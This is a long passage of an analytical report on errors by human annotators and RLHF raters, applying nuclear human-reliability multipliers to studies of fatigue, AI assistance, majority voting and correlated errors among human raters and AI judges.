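A company that cannot prevent errors can try to catch them by collecting several ratings and taking the majority. In the first round of the DeepMind study, each sentence had an average of 5.5 ratings. Individual raters were wrong 24.9% of the time, and the majority was wrong 19.4% of the time, a small improvement for more than five times the work. If five raters each made independent mistakes 25% of the time, their majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time, so the raters evidently tended to be wrong about the same sentences.

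Having the same rater check twice is cheaper than adding a second rater, but it probably catches fewer errors. On a second look, a rater can correct a misclick or read a line they skipped, but they can't fix an error caused by knowledge they lack. A second rater can fix that error only if they have the knowledge.

Annotators may still catch some errors by reviewing their own work. Those whose records Chew and colleagues analyzed rejected some of their own labels two months later, but nobody checked whether the changes were improvements. Few companies could wait two months for a review.

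Majority voting also differs from the peer checking that nuclear plants use. Raters who vote do not see each other's labels, so nobody has to defend a choice, and a rater who has found a decisive flaw still has only one vote. A reviewer who sees the first rater's label and reasons could recognize the flaw at once, but could also accept a mistaken label without much thought, a risk that AI assistants create too.

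### Help from an AI assistant

An AI assistant can help raters by finding evidence, but its conclusions can also mislead them. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker had low confidence. They showed separate groups of raters different parts of its output, including search results, quotations from websites, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. A group with no help was right 69.3% of the time.

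Only one kind of help made a statistically significant difference. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was correct shows why:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
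| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no AI output |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict followed them too readily, despite several warnings that the output could be misleading. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this. Raters who saw only the quotations had to reach their own conclusions, and they did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

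The improvement from quotations (p = 0.023) could easily be due to chance, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group. In the later round, when raters had more practice, quotations no longer improved their accuracy. The AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence score, lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 27%.

Dividing the work between people and the AI was more reliable. When the AI judged the sentences on which it had high confidence and unaided people judged the other 280, overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy was 91.3% when the raters had quotations, but those raters took part later and may have had more practice. In the last round, the same division with unaided raters reached 90.3%. People judged only about 15% of the sentences, all among the hardest for the AI. A more accurate AI would leave fewer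 sentences that people judge better than it does.

Experts also follow AI suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators assigned topics to paragraphs more than twice as fast when they had suggestions from a language model, and they tended to agree heavily with it. But only 44% of the model's topics matched those that experts assigned without suggestions. The faster annotators may have done less of the judging themselves. Since there was no independent answer key, some of the model's suggestions may also have been good ones that the unaided experts missed.

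Explanations do not necessarily help people find mistakes either. In a small study in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 participants judged AI answers with about 84% accuracy when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw a justification, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three AI models given the same task improved from an average of 55% to 85% with the justifications. A written justification can therefore help an AI rater considerably without helping a person.

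### Comparing the effects with HRA multipliers

The next table compares the experimental results with the HRA multipliers that fit them best. The observed ratio is the error rate under the worse condition divided by the rate under the better one, which is how IDHEAS-ECA defines a weight. The multipliers for complexity and a missing aid come from SPAR-H, and the rest from the NRC's tables for IDHEAS-ECA.

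| Worse condition | Error rate, better to worse | Observed ratio | Closest HRA multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit on judging headlines | About 32% to 36% | 1.1 | 2 for detection and understanding; 1.15 for decision-making |
| Plain text instead of linked claims | 34% to 38% | 1.1 | 1.5 for detection; 2 for understanding |
| No quotations from an AI assistant | 27% to 31% | 1.1 | 2, for an ordinary display instead of a good one |
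| One rater instead of a majority vote | 19% to 25% | 1.3 | 10 for detection; 1.1 for understanding and decision-making |
| Less practice | 17% to 25% | 1.4 | 3 |
| Sentences that the AI finds hard | 18% to 29% | 1.6 | 2 for moderate complexity; 5 for high complexity |

In every row, the multiplier and the measured effect have the same direction. Their sizes agree only where the multiplier is close to 1, and all the larger multipliers overstate the effect. The multipliers are only loosely matched to the experiments, since nobody developed them for rating, and another analyst might choose different ones. For example, two entries in the NRC's tables could cover the lack of a second checker. The weight of 10 for detection comes from the entry for work processes, while the entry for staffing has only a placeholder of 1.1.

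The higher the starting error rate, the less a condition can multiply it. A condition could multiply a 0.1% error rate by 10, but it can't multiply a 20% rate by more than 5, because at 100% every label is wrong.

The practical limit is even lower when raters choose between two responses, because a rater who learns nothing from the text can guess and be right half the time. A condition that only reduces the information raters take in, such as a deadline or a cluttered screen, can therefore raise the error rate to 50% at most, which is 2.5 times a starting rate of 20% and about 1.5 times the 34% in the DxHF study. Only a condition that misleads raters, such as a confident but mistaken answer, can push the rate above 50%.

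SPAR-H's odds-based correction does not enforce this second limit. Multiplying the odds of error by 10 raises an error rate of 20% to 71%, which is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing between two options.

**Easy and hard comparisons together.** A large multiplier could still be correct for easy comparisons even if the overall error rate barely changes. Suppose raters get 2% of easy comparisons wrong and guess on hard ones, getting half of them wrong. If 60% of comparisons are easy, the overall error rate is about 21%. If a poor interface multiplies errors on the easy comparisons by 5, to 10%, it can't make the guesses worse, so the overall rate rises only to 26%, a ratio of 1.2.

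Unreliable reference labels also hide how much a condition changes raters' error rates. In the DxHF study, the mismatch with the reference labels fell from 38.4% with plain text to 33.7% with DxHF. Suppose 30% of the reference labels were wrong or reflected an unusual taste, and raters' mistakes were unrelated to this. A rater who never made a mistake would still differ from the reference 30% of the time. The raters' true error rates would then be about 21% with plain text and 9% with DxHF, a ratio of 2.3, which is close to the NRC's weight of 2 for understanding. If only 20% of the reference labels were unreliable, the ratio would be 1.3. Whether the experiment supports or contradicts the HRA multiplier therefore depends on the share of unreliable reference labels, which nobody has measured for those ten pairs.

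An experiment on easy comparisons with known answers would avoid all of these problems and cost less. A company would need about 140 labels per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the poor screen in the example at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 1,200 if it mixed easy and hard comparisons. The result would show how much the screen matters when raters can find the answer, which is the situation that HRA multipliers describe, but not how often raters fail on the hard comparisons.

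## Fatigue and long sessions in annotation records

Long sessions probably make raters miss more flaws, but annotation records do not yet show how many more. In laboratory experiments, people start to miss more signals after about 20 minutes of continuous attention. In an annotation project that logged the time of every label, agreement between annotators fell sharply over ten weeks, but fatigue is one of several possible reasons.

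### Fatigue in the HRA tables

The NRC's weights for fatigue in IDHEAS-ECA are mostly small, except for detection:

| Condition | Detection | Understanding | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes of demanding work that needs continuous attention | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| More than four hours of mentally demanding work | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Sleep deprivation | 2 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| Sudden drop in workload from high to normal | 1.8 | 1.1 | No weight |
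| Sudden rise in workload after a long quiet period | 1.2 | 1.2 | No weight |

These weights matter more for rating when the flaw is hard to find. In the earlier example of the two programs, the estimated chance of failure with clear guidelines was about 5%. The weights for 30 minutes of continuous attention raise it only to about 6%, because that analysis assumes the flaw is easy to spot. If the rater has to search for the flaw, the same weights raise the estimate from about 10% to 17%. Adding the weights for more than four hours of work brings it to 22%, although this may count the same tiredness twice.

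HEART has multipliers for lost sleep and for the time of day. Bell and Williams raised the sleep multiplier from 1.1 to 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep. It compounds, so two days without sleep multiply the error rate by 1.44. In the same review, they added the multiplier for time of day, which makes the error rate 2.4 times as high around 3 a.m., the least reliable hour, as around 4 p.m., the most reliable. They also found some evidence that reliability dips after lunch, which raises errors by a factor of about 1.3.

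The multiplier for lost sleep may be much too low. Bell and Williams base it on a finding that human reliability falls by about 20% for every 24 hours without sleep. If reliability means the share of correct answers, someone who is normally right 95% of the time would be right only 76% of the time after a night without sleep. Their error rate would rise from 5% to 24%, which is nearly fivefold rather than a fifth higher. A review of 247 papers on sleep loss supports the larger figure. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft of the NRC's database by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, reports from the review that accuracy on complex tasks falls by about 0.9% for each hour awake during the night, or about 22% over 24 hours. During the day, the loss is about 0.4% per hour.

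### How attention declines

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In a study of radar operators, the chance of detecting a signal fell the longer they had been on watch, and it fell most when signals were brief, faint and rare. Across the experiments that Xing and colleagues collected, detection errors began to rise after about 20 minutes and had roughly doubled by 40 minutes. The size of the increase varied greatly with the task:

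| Task | Error rate early on | Error rate later |
|---|---|---|
| Detect clear signals | 0.7% (first 9 minutes) | 2.2% (minutes 18–27) |
| Detect degraded signals | 7% (first 9 minutes) | 14% (minutes 18–27) |
| Press a button only for rare signals | 20% (first 10 minutes) | 42% (minutes 40–50) |
| Press a button for every ordinary signal and hold back for rare ones | 22% (first 10 minutes) | 26% (minutes 40–50) |
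| Tell apart clearly different line lengths, shown together | 12% (first 10 minutes) | 13% (minutes 20–30) |
| Tell apart clearly different line lengths, shown one after the other | 13% (first 10 minutes) | 31% (minutes 20–30) |

Errors tripled when signals were clear and doubled when they were degraded, but the absolute increase was larger for degraded signals. As in the experiments on working conditions, a higher starting error rate limited how large the multiplier could be.

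Raters may hold their attention better than radar operators, because they have to respond to every item. The people who pressed a button for each ordinary signal missed only slightly more rare ones after 40 minutes, while those who waited for a rare signal missed twice as many. The experiment with lines also suggests that showing two responses side by side helps, since people who had to remember the first line did much worse as time went on. But when the lines were hard to tell apart, errors rose from 21% to 47% even with both on the screen. Comparing two long answers of similar quality may be more like this harder task.

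### Missing rare flaws

A rater's overall error rate can fall during a long session while the most serious errors become more common. In a 2017 thesis on passport control, Fysh had people spend about 20 minutes judging 200 pairs of photographs, of which 184 showed the same person and 16 showed different people. Between the first and last quarters, errors on matching pairs fell from 32% to 25%, but errors on mismatched pairs, which are equivalent to accepting an impostor, rose from 34% to 46%. If each quarter had the same mix of pairs, the overall error rate fell from about 32% to 27%, so a manager who looked only at that rate would conclude that the participants were improving.

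These figures come from the table in Xing and colleagues' draft. Their written summary describes the error rate for mismatched pairs as roughly constant, so the rise is less certain than the fall. Either way, the participants seem to have leaned toward the answer that was usually right rather than becoming worse at everything.

A rater who has seen 50 well-written and accurate answers could start to assume that a well-written answer is accurate. The resulting errors would systematically favor well-written answers, but the overall error rate would barely change if few of those answers contained a serious flaw.

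Fatigue can also change how people use information. In a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, participants handling emergencies during the day checked information 1.1 times a minute in the first part of the session and 0.8 times a minute in the last. In another experiment, students who had just finished a two-hour final exam relied more on what they read first when evaluating a job candidate from a written summary. Raters already give too much weight to the opening of a response, and fatigue could strengthen this bias. These findings are not error rates, so they are hard to turn into HRA multipliers.

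### Three annotators and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) studies an annotation project in South Africa. Three undergraduates, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practiced on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labeled seven batches of 500 between March 14 and May 24. Each worked on their own schedule and could not see the others' labels. The university paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush.

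The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than if they picked labels at random:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh and last. With five possible labels, two annotators therefore agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which is conventionally rated "excellent" but does not show the decline.

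Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for long runs of identical labels, a possible sign that the annotators had stopped thinking about each tweet. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three annotators. For those two, runs of five or more also became more common from the fifth batch onward, when agreement fell most.

Longer runs are weak evidence of inattention, however, because they also depend on how often an annotator uses each label. In the final dataset, about 42% of tweets were neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive. In random order, labels in these proportions would form runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. An annotator who labeled 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.9, even if they read every tweet carefully. The runs could have grown because later batches contained more neutral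 tweets, or because annotators became more willing to call a tweet neutral.

Speed was not a useful warning sign. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the drop came early, while agreement was still high. Tweets that the annotators disagreed about took no less time than the others, so the early gain in speed looks more like the result of practice than of carelessness.

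### Labeling at the same time

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three annotators had labeled a tweet:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. They recommend having all annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together in an online session.

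Agreement of 0.98 is surprisingly high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. At nine to 20 seconds per tweet, three people can label the same tweet within a minute of each other only if they stay within about three to seven tweets of each other. They may have been sitting together, and although the annotation software hid their labels from one another, they could have discussed the tweets. The timestamps don't show whether they did. If so, the high agreement partly reflects shared answers, which would make the labels more alike without making them more accurate.

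The time gap is also hard to separate from the decline in agreement over the project. In the first two batches, the annotators labeled each tweet less than a day apart on average, while in the seventh the average gap was more than 20 days. If every tweet in the seventh batch had a gap of more than a day, the kappa expected from the table would be about 0.65, close to the actual 0.60. So the change in schedule could explain most of the decline, but something else that changed between March and May could equally explain the link between gaps and disagreement. Comparing tweets with short and long gaps within the same batch would help to separate these explanations.

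### Other explanations for the decline

Fatigue from long sessions is unlikely to explain why agreement was lowest in the later batches. At nine seconds per tweet, a batch of 500 takes about 75 minutes, so each annotator probably spent around ten hours labeling over ten weeks. They also split the later batches into more sessions, with longer rests between them.

The annotators may have been tired for other reasons. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines at the end of the academic quarter, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues think these pressures led the annotators to spread out their work. The same pressures could also have reduced their sleep or their interest in the task. That would be a real effect of fatigue, but shorter labeling sessions would not fix it.

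Later tweets may have been harder, but the researchers found little sign of this in the measures they had. Agreement was nearly the same for short and long tweets, and identical for tweets that software clearly recognized as Setswana and those it took for another language. But neither measure captures irony or indirect criticism, which the researchers identify as the main source of confusion between negative and neutral. There were more disagreements of this kind in the last four batches than earlier, partly because those batches contained more tweets.

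The annotators' standards could also have drifted apart after training. The guidelines told them to label a factual statement about a bad event neutral and an explicit judgment negative. One annotator might have gradually come to apply that rule more strictly than another, without either being tired. To detect drift, a project can repeat some early items in later batches and check whether annotators label them the same way. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend such repeats but did not use them, and they had no independent answers to check accuracy against.

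Abdulmumin and colleagues mention an earlier set of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá tweets in which agreement also declined across batches, but nobody investigated why. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study, however, made fewer errors in a later round, though practice may not be the only reason. Raters can also improve with practice from week to week while getting worse with fatigue within each session. Averages over whole batches would show only the net effect.

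### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

If a company knew how tired its raters were, it could give difficult items to the most alert ones. In the master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) built a recommender that ranks the available annotators for each item using their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, along with information about the item. The recommender is designed for active learning, which saves money by requesting labels only for the items likely to improve the model most.

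Mortágua tested the recommender on simulated annotators. The simulation drew on published research about how mood and alertness vary over the day. It set fatigue to worsen performance by 2% in some runs and 4% in others. The tasks included recognizing handwritten digits and predicting who survived the Titanic. Using mood and fatigue as well as past accuracy reduced annotation errors and, to a lesser extent, improved the trained model's accuracy.

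In the simulation, Mortágua made fatigue reduce accuracy and gave the recommender information about fatigue, so it is not surprising that the information helped. A real company would have to estimate fatigue from what raters report or how they work, and both are unreliable. Raters who lose work when they say they are tired have a reason not to say so, and the Setswana project shows that fatigue is hard to infer from speed or runs of labels.

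### Breaks, shorter sessions and rotation

The vigilance experiments are a reason to try breaks after 20 to 30 minutes when raters have to search for rare flaws. They cannot show how long a break should be, because they measured how much performance declines during unbroken work but not how much it recovers after a rest. The case for breaks is weaker for easy side-by-side comparisons, since people comparing clearly different lines on the same screen hardly got worse in half an hour.

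Frequent changes of task could also cause errors. Xing and colleagues cite records of air traffic controllers' errors, most of which occurred in the first 30 minutes after a controller took over a position. These are counts rather than rates, and more errors would occur early even if the risk never changed, because every turn at a position includes a first 30 minutes but not necessarily a second hour. But a controller who has just taken over may also lack a full picture of the traffic. A rater who moves from checking programs to judging medical answers similarly has to recall a different set of guidelines, so rotating every few minutes could cause more errors than it prevents.

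Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest a rest break or a discussion of the guidelines when an annotator's average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8, but they did not test this rule. An ordinary change in the mix of labels can push the average past 1.8, so a company would do better to compare each annotator's runs with the length expected from that annotator's own labels.

A company could test breaks by randomly assigning raters to rest after 20 minutes or after an hour, and by randomizing the order of the comparisons so that hard ones do not collect at the end. It would need to count missed flaws separately from other errors, because the overall error rate can fall while misses increase. Counting misses separately requires a larger experiment. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in misses from 20% to 40% takes about 80 flawed comparisons in each group. If only 5% of comparisons contain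 a serious flaw, each group has to rate about 1,600 comparisons. The company could plant extra flaws to save money, but raters would then meet flaws more often than in normal work and might watch for them more carefully.

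## Errors that raters share

Adding raters removes fewer errors when the raters tend to be wrong about the same comparisons. If two raters each err on 12% of comparisons and their errors are independent, both err on 1.4% of comparisons. That share can be several times higher if the same confusing guideline misleads them both. Nobody appears to have measured how strongly the errors of RLHF raters are correlated, so the evidence comes from HRA formulas, other kinds of labeling and studies of AI judges.

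### THERP's five levels of dependence

A supervisor who checks an operator's work gives a power plant a second chance to catch an error. Multiplying the two people's error probabilities would give a very low chance that both fail, but this is valid only if they fail independently. THERP, the older nuclear method behind many of SPAR-H's numbers, therefore uses a higher probability for the second failure once the first has happened. Hamza's 2024 thesis, *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, describes THERP's five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the second person's usual error probability, and the last two columns apply the formulas to raters who each err 12% of the time.

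| Dependence | Example | Chance of second error after the first | With N = 12% | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Routine display checks, well separated in time | N | 12% | 1.4% |
| Low | New crewmates who have little confidence in each other | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 16% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Supervisor and operators working together in normal conditions | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 25% | 2.9% |
| High | Operator checking a supervisor's work | (1 + N) / 2 | 56% | 6.7% |
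| Complete | Skipping a step that later steps rely on | 1 | 100% | 12% |

A second rater whose errors are independent would get 88% of the first rater's mistakes right. At high dependence, the figure is 44%.

The formulas change nuclear estimates far more than they change estimates for raters. If two tasks each fail once in a thousand attempts, high dependence raises the chance that both fail from one in a million to about one in 2,000, an increase of about 500 times. For the two raters, the chance increases less than fivefold.

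SPAR-H uses the same formulas and adds a rule for longer series: analysts must assign at least moderate dependence to the third error and at least high dependence to the fourth. If four raters each err 12% of the time, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.02% if their errors are independent, and 0.27% under SPAR-H's minimum levels, starting with low dependence for the second rater. These levels are based on judgment, and in the Halden simulator study a standard dependence rule made most teams too pessimistic about crews that had already failed once.

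### How many independent raters a group is worth

Each of THERP's dependence levels corresponds to a correlation between raters' errors. If two raters have the same error rate N and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second errs when the first has erred is N + ρ(1 − N). This formula matches THERP's for the five levels when ρ is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1.

The same correlation determines the effective sample size, which is the number of independent raters whose combined votes would be equally precise:

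n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five raters are worth about 3.2 independent ones at moderate dependence and 1.7 at high dependence. As the group grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between raters, so no number of raters is worth more than seven independent ones at moderate dependence or two at high dependence. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent voters.

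### When one failure leads to another

A THERP level shows how much dependence the analyst expects, but not what produces it. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes the NRC's newer model, which starts from how the first failure changes the conditions for the next task. The analyst checks whether the two tasks involve the same system, people, place or procedure, or happen close together in time. Each link can have specific effects. For example, a crew may carry a misunderstanding into the second task or have less time for it.

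In the quick version of the analysis, each effect adds its own chance of failure, P_d, to the second task's usual error probability, P₂:

P = 1 − (1 − P₂) × (1 − P_d1) × (1 − P_d2) × …

Suppose a reviewer working alone misjudges 12% of comparisons. Suppose also that a reviewer who can see the first rater's label has a 20% chance of accepting a wrong label without checking it. The reviewer then fails to correct about 30% of the first rater's errors (1 − 0.88 × 0.80). Hiding the label would remove the risk of accepting it unchecked.

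The model also suits successive labels from one person, since a rater who misunderstands "helpful" in one comparison will probably misunderstand it in the next. Kichline and colleagues treat a relevant success between two failures as ending the dependence between them. That assumption is less safe for raters, who can choose the better response by luck and still misunderstand the guideline.

When raters cannot see each other's labels, one rater's mistake does not change the other's conditions. A confusing guideline that misleads both is a common cause of their errors. Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to count conditions as effects of the first failure if they would have existed without it. Rewriting the guideline might remove the common cause, but hiding labels does not.

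The NRC's model makes one exception, which applies when both tasks use the same procedure, the procedure's ambiguity probably caused the first failure, and there is no opportunity to recover between the tasks. The analyst then assumes that the second task is certain to fail. This assumption is too severe for preference labels, because a confused rater can still pick the better response.

### One guideline, many raters

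Suppose a project's guidelines are clear for 90% of comparisons and confusing for 10%. Each rater errs on 5% of the clear comparisons and 75% of the confusing ones, so the overall error rate is again 12%. Two raters who never see each other's labels both err on 5.9% of comparisons, four times the rate for independent errors. Voting helps far less than it would if every comparison carried the same 12% risk:

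| Raters voting | Majority wrong, same risk on every comparison | Majority wrong, confusing guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

With more raters, the majority becomes almost always right on the clear comparisons and almost always wrong on the confusing ones. *Odds Law* proves the general rule that the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If the guideline misled each rater only 45% of the time, enough raters would outvote the mistake.

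Clear rules do not prevent shared errors if people tend to apply them loosely. Researchers usually count an AI-written summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found signs that people often accept a summary when most of it is correct. They had five AI judges rate each sentence of summaries that already had an overall human label. The human labels matched the average sentence rating better than the lowest one for all five judges in two of the four datasets, and for three of the five in the other two.

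In one dataset, 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful contained at least one sentence that all five AI judges flagged as unsupported. An annotator rechecked 28 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 22 were unsupported. In the other datasets, between 2% and 14% of the summaries had a sentence that all five judges flagged. Zhang and colleagues did not compare individual raters, so they could not calculate the correlation between raters' errors. But if most raters excuse a single false sentence, the majority label will still be "faithful".

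### Rare flaws

When flaws are rare, a whole group of raters can become too ready to assume that nothing is wrong. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and the miss rate under majority voting rose as the number of voters increased from one to seven. When cancerous cells were more common, voting reduced misses.

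Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on a medical labeling platform. Participants labeled images in which 20% of the cells were cancerous, and received feedback on other images with known answers. When 20% of the cells in the feedback images were also cancerous, individuals missed about 35–40% of cancerous cells, and a majority vote of nine participants missed 28%. If individuals had made errors independently at those rates, the majority vote would still have missed about 17–27%. Much of the majority vote's error therefore came from the high individual miss rate.

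Raising the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. In another remedy, the researchers kept the share at 20% but asked participants how likely each cell was to be cancerous. They then used the images with known answers to correct each person's estimates and then the group's average, which reduced the group's misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. So known answers can correct a shared bias that voting does not remove. A rating project could also adapt the first remedy by including serious flaws more often in the comparisons on which it gives feedback, without changing the rest of the work.

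### Measured gains from majority voting

Majority voting looked very effective in an early study of AI systems that write software. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three experts judge whether the work of three such systems met 365 requirements. The experts then discussed their answers until they agreed, and the researchers used this consensus as the reference. The last column of the table shows the error rate expected if the experts' errors had been independent.

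| System judged | Individual experts' error rates | Majority's error rate | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 7%, 8%, 17% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 9%, 13%, 24% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| OpenHands | 10%, 11%, 22% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

For two of the systems, the vote worked almost as well as it would have if errors were independent. But the same three people produced the reference, so a mistake they all made and never questioned counted as correct. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, where the reference labels came from other people, majority voting reduced errors much less. The tasks also differed, but the comparison suggests that a group's consensus is a poor standard for measuring the errors its members share.

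Voting can also help with more subjective labels. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) reports that taking readers' most common guess reduced their typical error from 1.57 to 0.99, although 22% of the votes needed a tie-break. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), AI labels generally agreed more with the majority vote of three human coders than with individual coders, which suggests that voting canceled some of the coders' individual variation.

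In a simulation of image labeling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reported that agreement improved little beyond six to eight raters. Agreement was lower when groups of raters followed different conventions. Neither result shows whether the labels were correct.

### Correlated errors among AI judges

Researchers have measured shared errors more directly in AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges (five open-weight models, each with two prompts) on preference pairs with trusted labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

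Three stronger models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These figures do not apply to people, but a company could measure its raters' shared errors the same way, by giving them all the same comparisons with known answers.

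A group with a larger effective size can still make worse decisions. The majority vote of the three stronger models was right on 93.3% of pairs. Hossain and colleagues also tested a mixed group of 11 judges that was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, and its majority vote was right on only 91.5%.

A second opinion sometimes adds almost no information. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) analyzed AI judgments on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. Later judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was correct and 68.5% when it was wrong. Suppose we start with 60% confidence in a label, and reviewers independently approve 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. Two approvals would raise our confidence to 96%. If a shared bias makes reviewers approve wrong labels as often as correct ones, our confidence should stay at 60%.

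Yang and colleagues propose tracking both the chance that the label is correct and the chance that raters share a bias, and switching to a different source of evidence when either could explain the raters' agreement. In one of their tests, two AI judges received background information with the wrong publication date for *The Hobbit*, and both gave the wrong answer. A third judge, which looked up its own evidence instead of receiving that information, corrected the error. For a comparison of two programs, running the code would provide this kind of separate evidence.

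### Stress as a shared cause

Working conditions could also bias many raters in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work under prolonged stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional support. They expect such raters to favor responses that validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's feelings and delay practical advice. They offer no direct evidence that this has happened.

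Their model modifies the Bradley-Terry formula so that a response's score depends on the rater's state, s, as well as on the response:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A(s) − r_B(s)))

When a rater's state, such as stress, affects their judgments, the labels reflect an average over the states that raters were in. In a simplified model, a fraction f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, which changes their chance of preferring response A by δ. The overall preference for A then shifts by f × δ. If stress affects 20% of labels and raises the preference for A by 15 percentage points in those labels, the overall shift is three points. The shift is the same whether or not the raters' errors are correlated, and collecting more labels under the same conditions does not reduce it.

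Correlation among raters makes such a shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share working conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. If each rater gives one label, 1,000 independent raters could measure an evenly split preference to within about three percentage points. With 48, the margin is about 14 points, and a three-point shift would fall well within that margin. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has directly measured it among RLHF raters.

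Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Raters prefer unconditional validation more strongly as their total exposure to distressing content increases.
- Affected models show the emotional style most strongly in response to prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least in response to neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, working under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
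- When a user is distressed, affected models offer more validation relative to practical advice.
- When a prompt falls between a request for support and a safety risk, affected models tend to engage supportively instead of giving a standard refusal.

Only the first concerns raters directly, and testing it requires companies' private records. Even with those records, any difference between raters might arise because those with more exposure received different comparisons. The other four concern models, whose emotional style could also come from deliberate design or from the instructions a company gives the finished model.

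The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and ambiguous safety situations. Researchers would collect at least five responses per prompt from each model, then measure features such as how early validation appears and how often the model suggests professional help. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an openly released model.

The pilot can test whether these measurements are reliable, but not whether stressed raters caused the style. The OpenAI model GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons for Tülu 3's preference training, so any change at that stage would be little evidence about human raters' working conditions.

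### What reports on working conditions can establish

Journalists and researchers have documented harsh conditions in related jobs, mostly content moderation and safety labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of low pay, insecure contracts, high daily volumes, little mental health support and repeated exposure to violent or abusive material. One is a January 2023 *Time* investigation of Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

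The conditions could affect preference labels if workers carry the strain of safety labeling into preference comparisons, or if the comparisons themselves include prompts about abuse or self-harm. Public sources rarely show how many people do both kinds of work or what each person has seen.

Such reports can show that many workers share a stressful condition, which is enough reason to treat it as a possible common cause of error. But because they do not connect working conditions to individual labels, they cannot show how often those workers choose the wrong response or which responses they favor. An analyst who used them to choose an HRA multiplier for stress would be guessing at the size of the effect.

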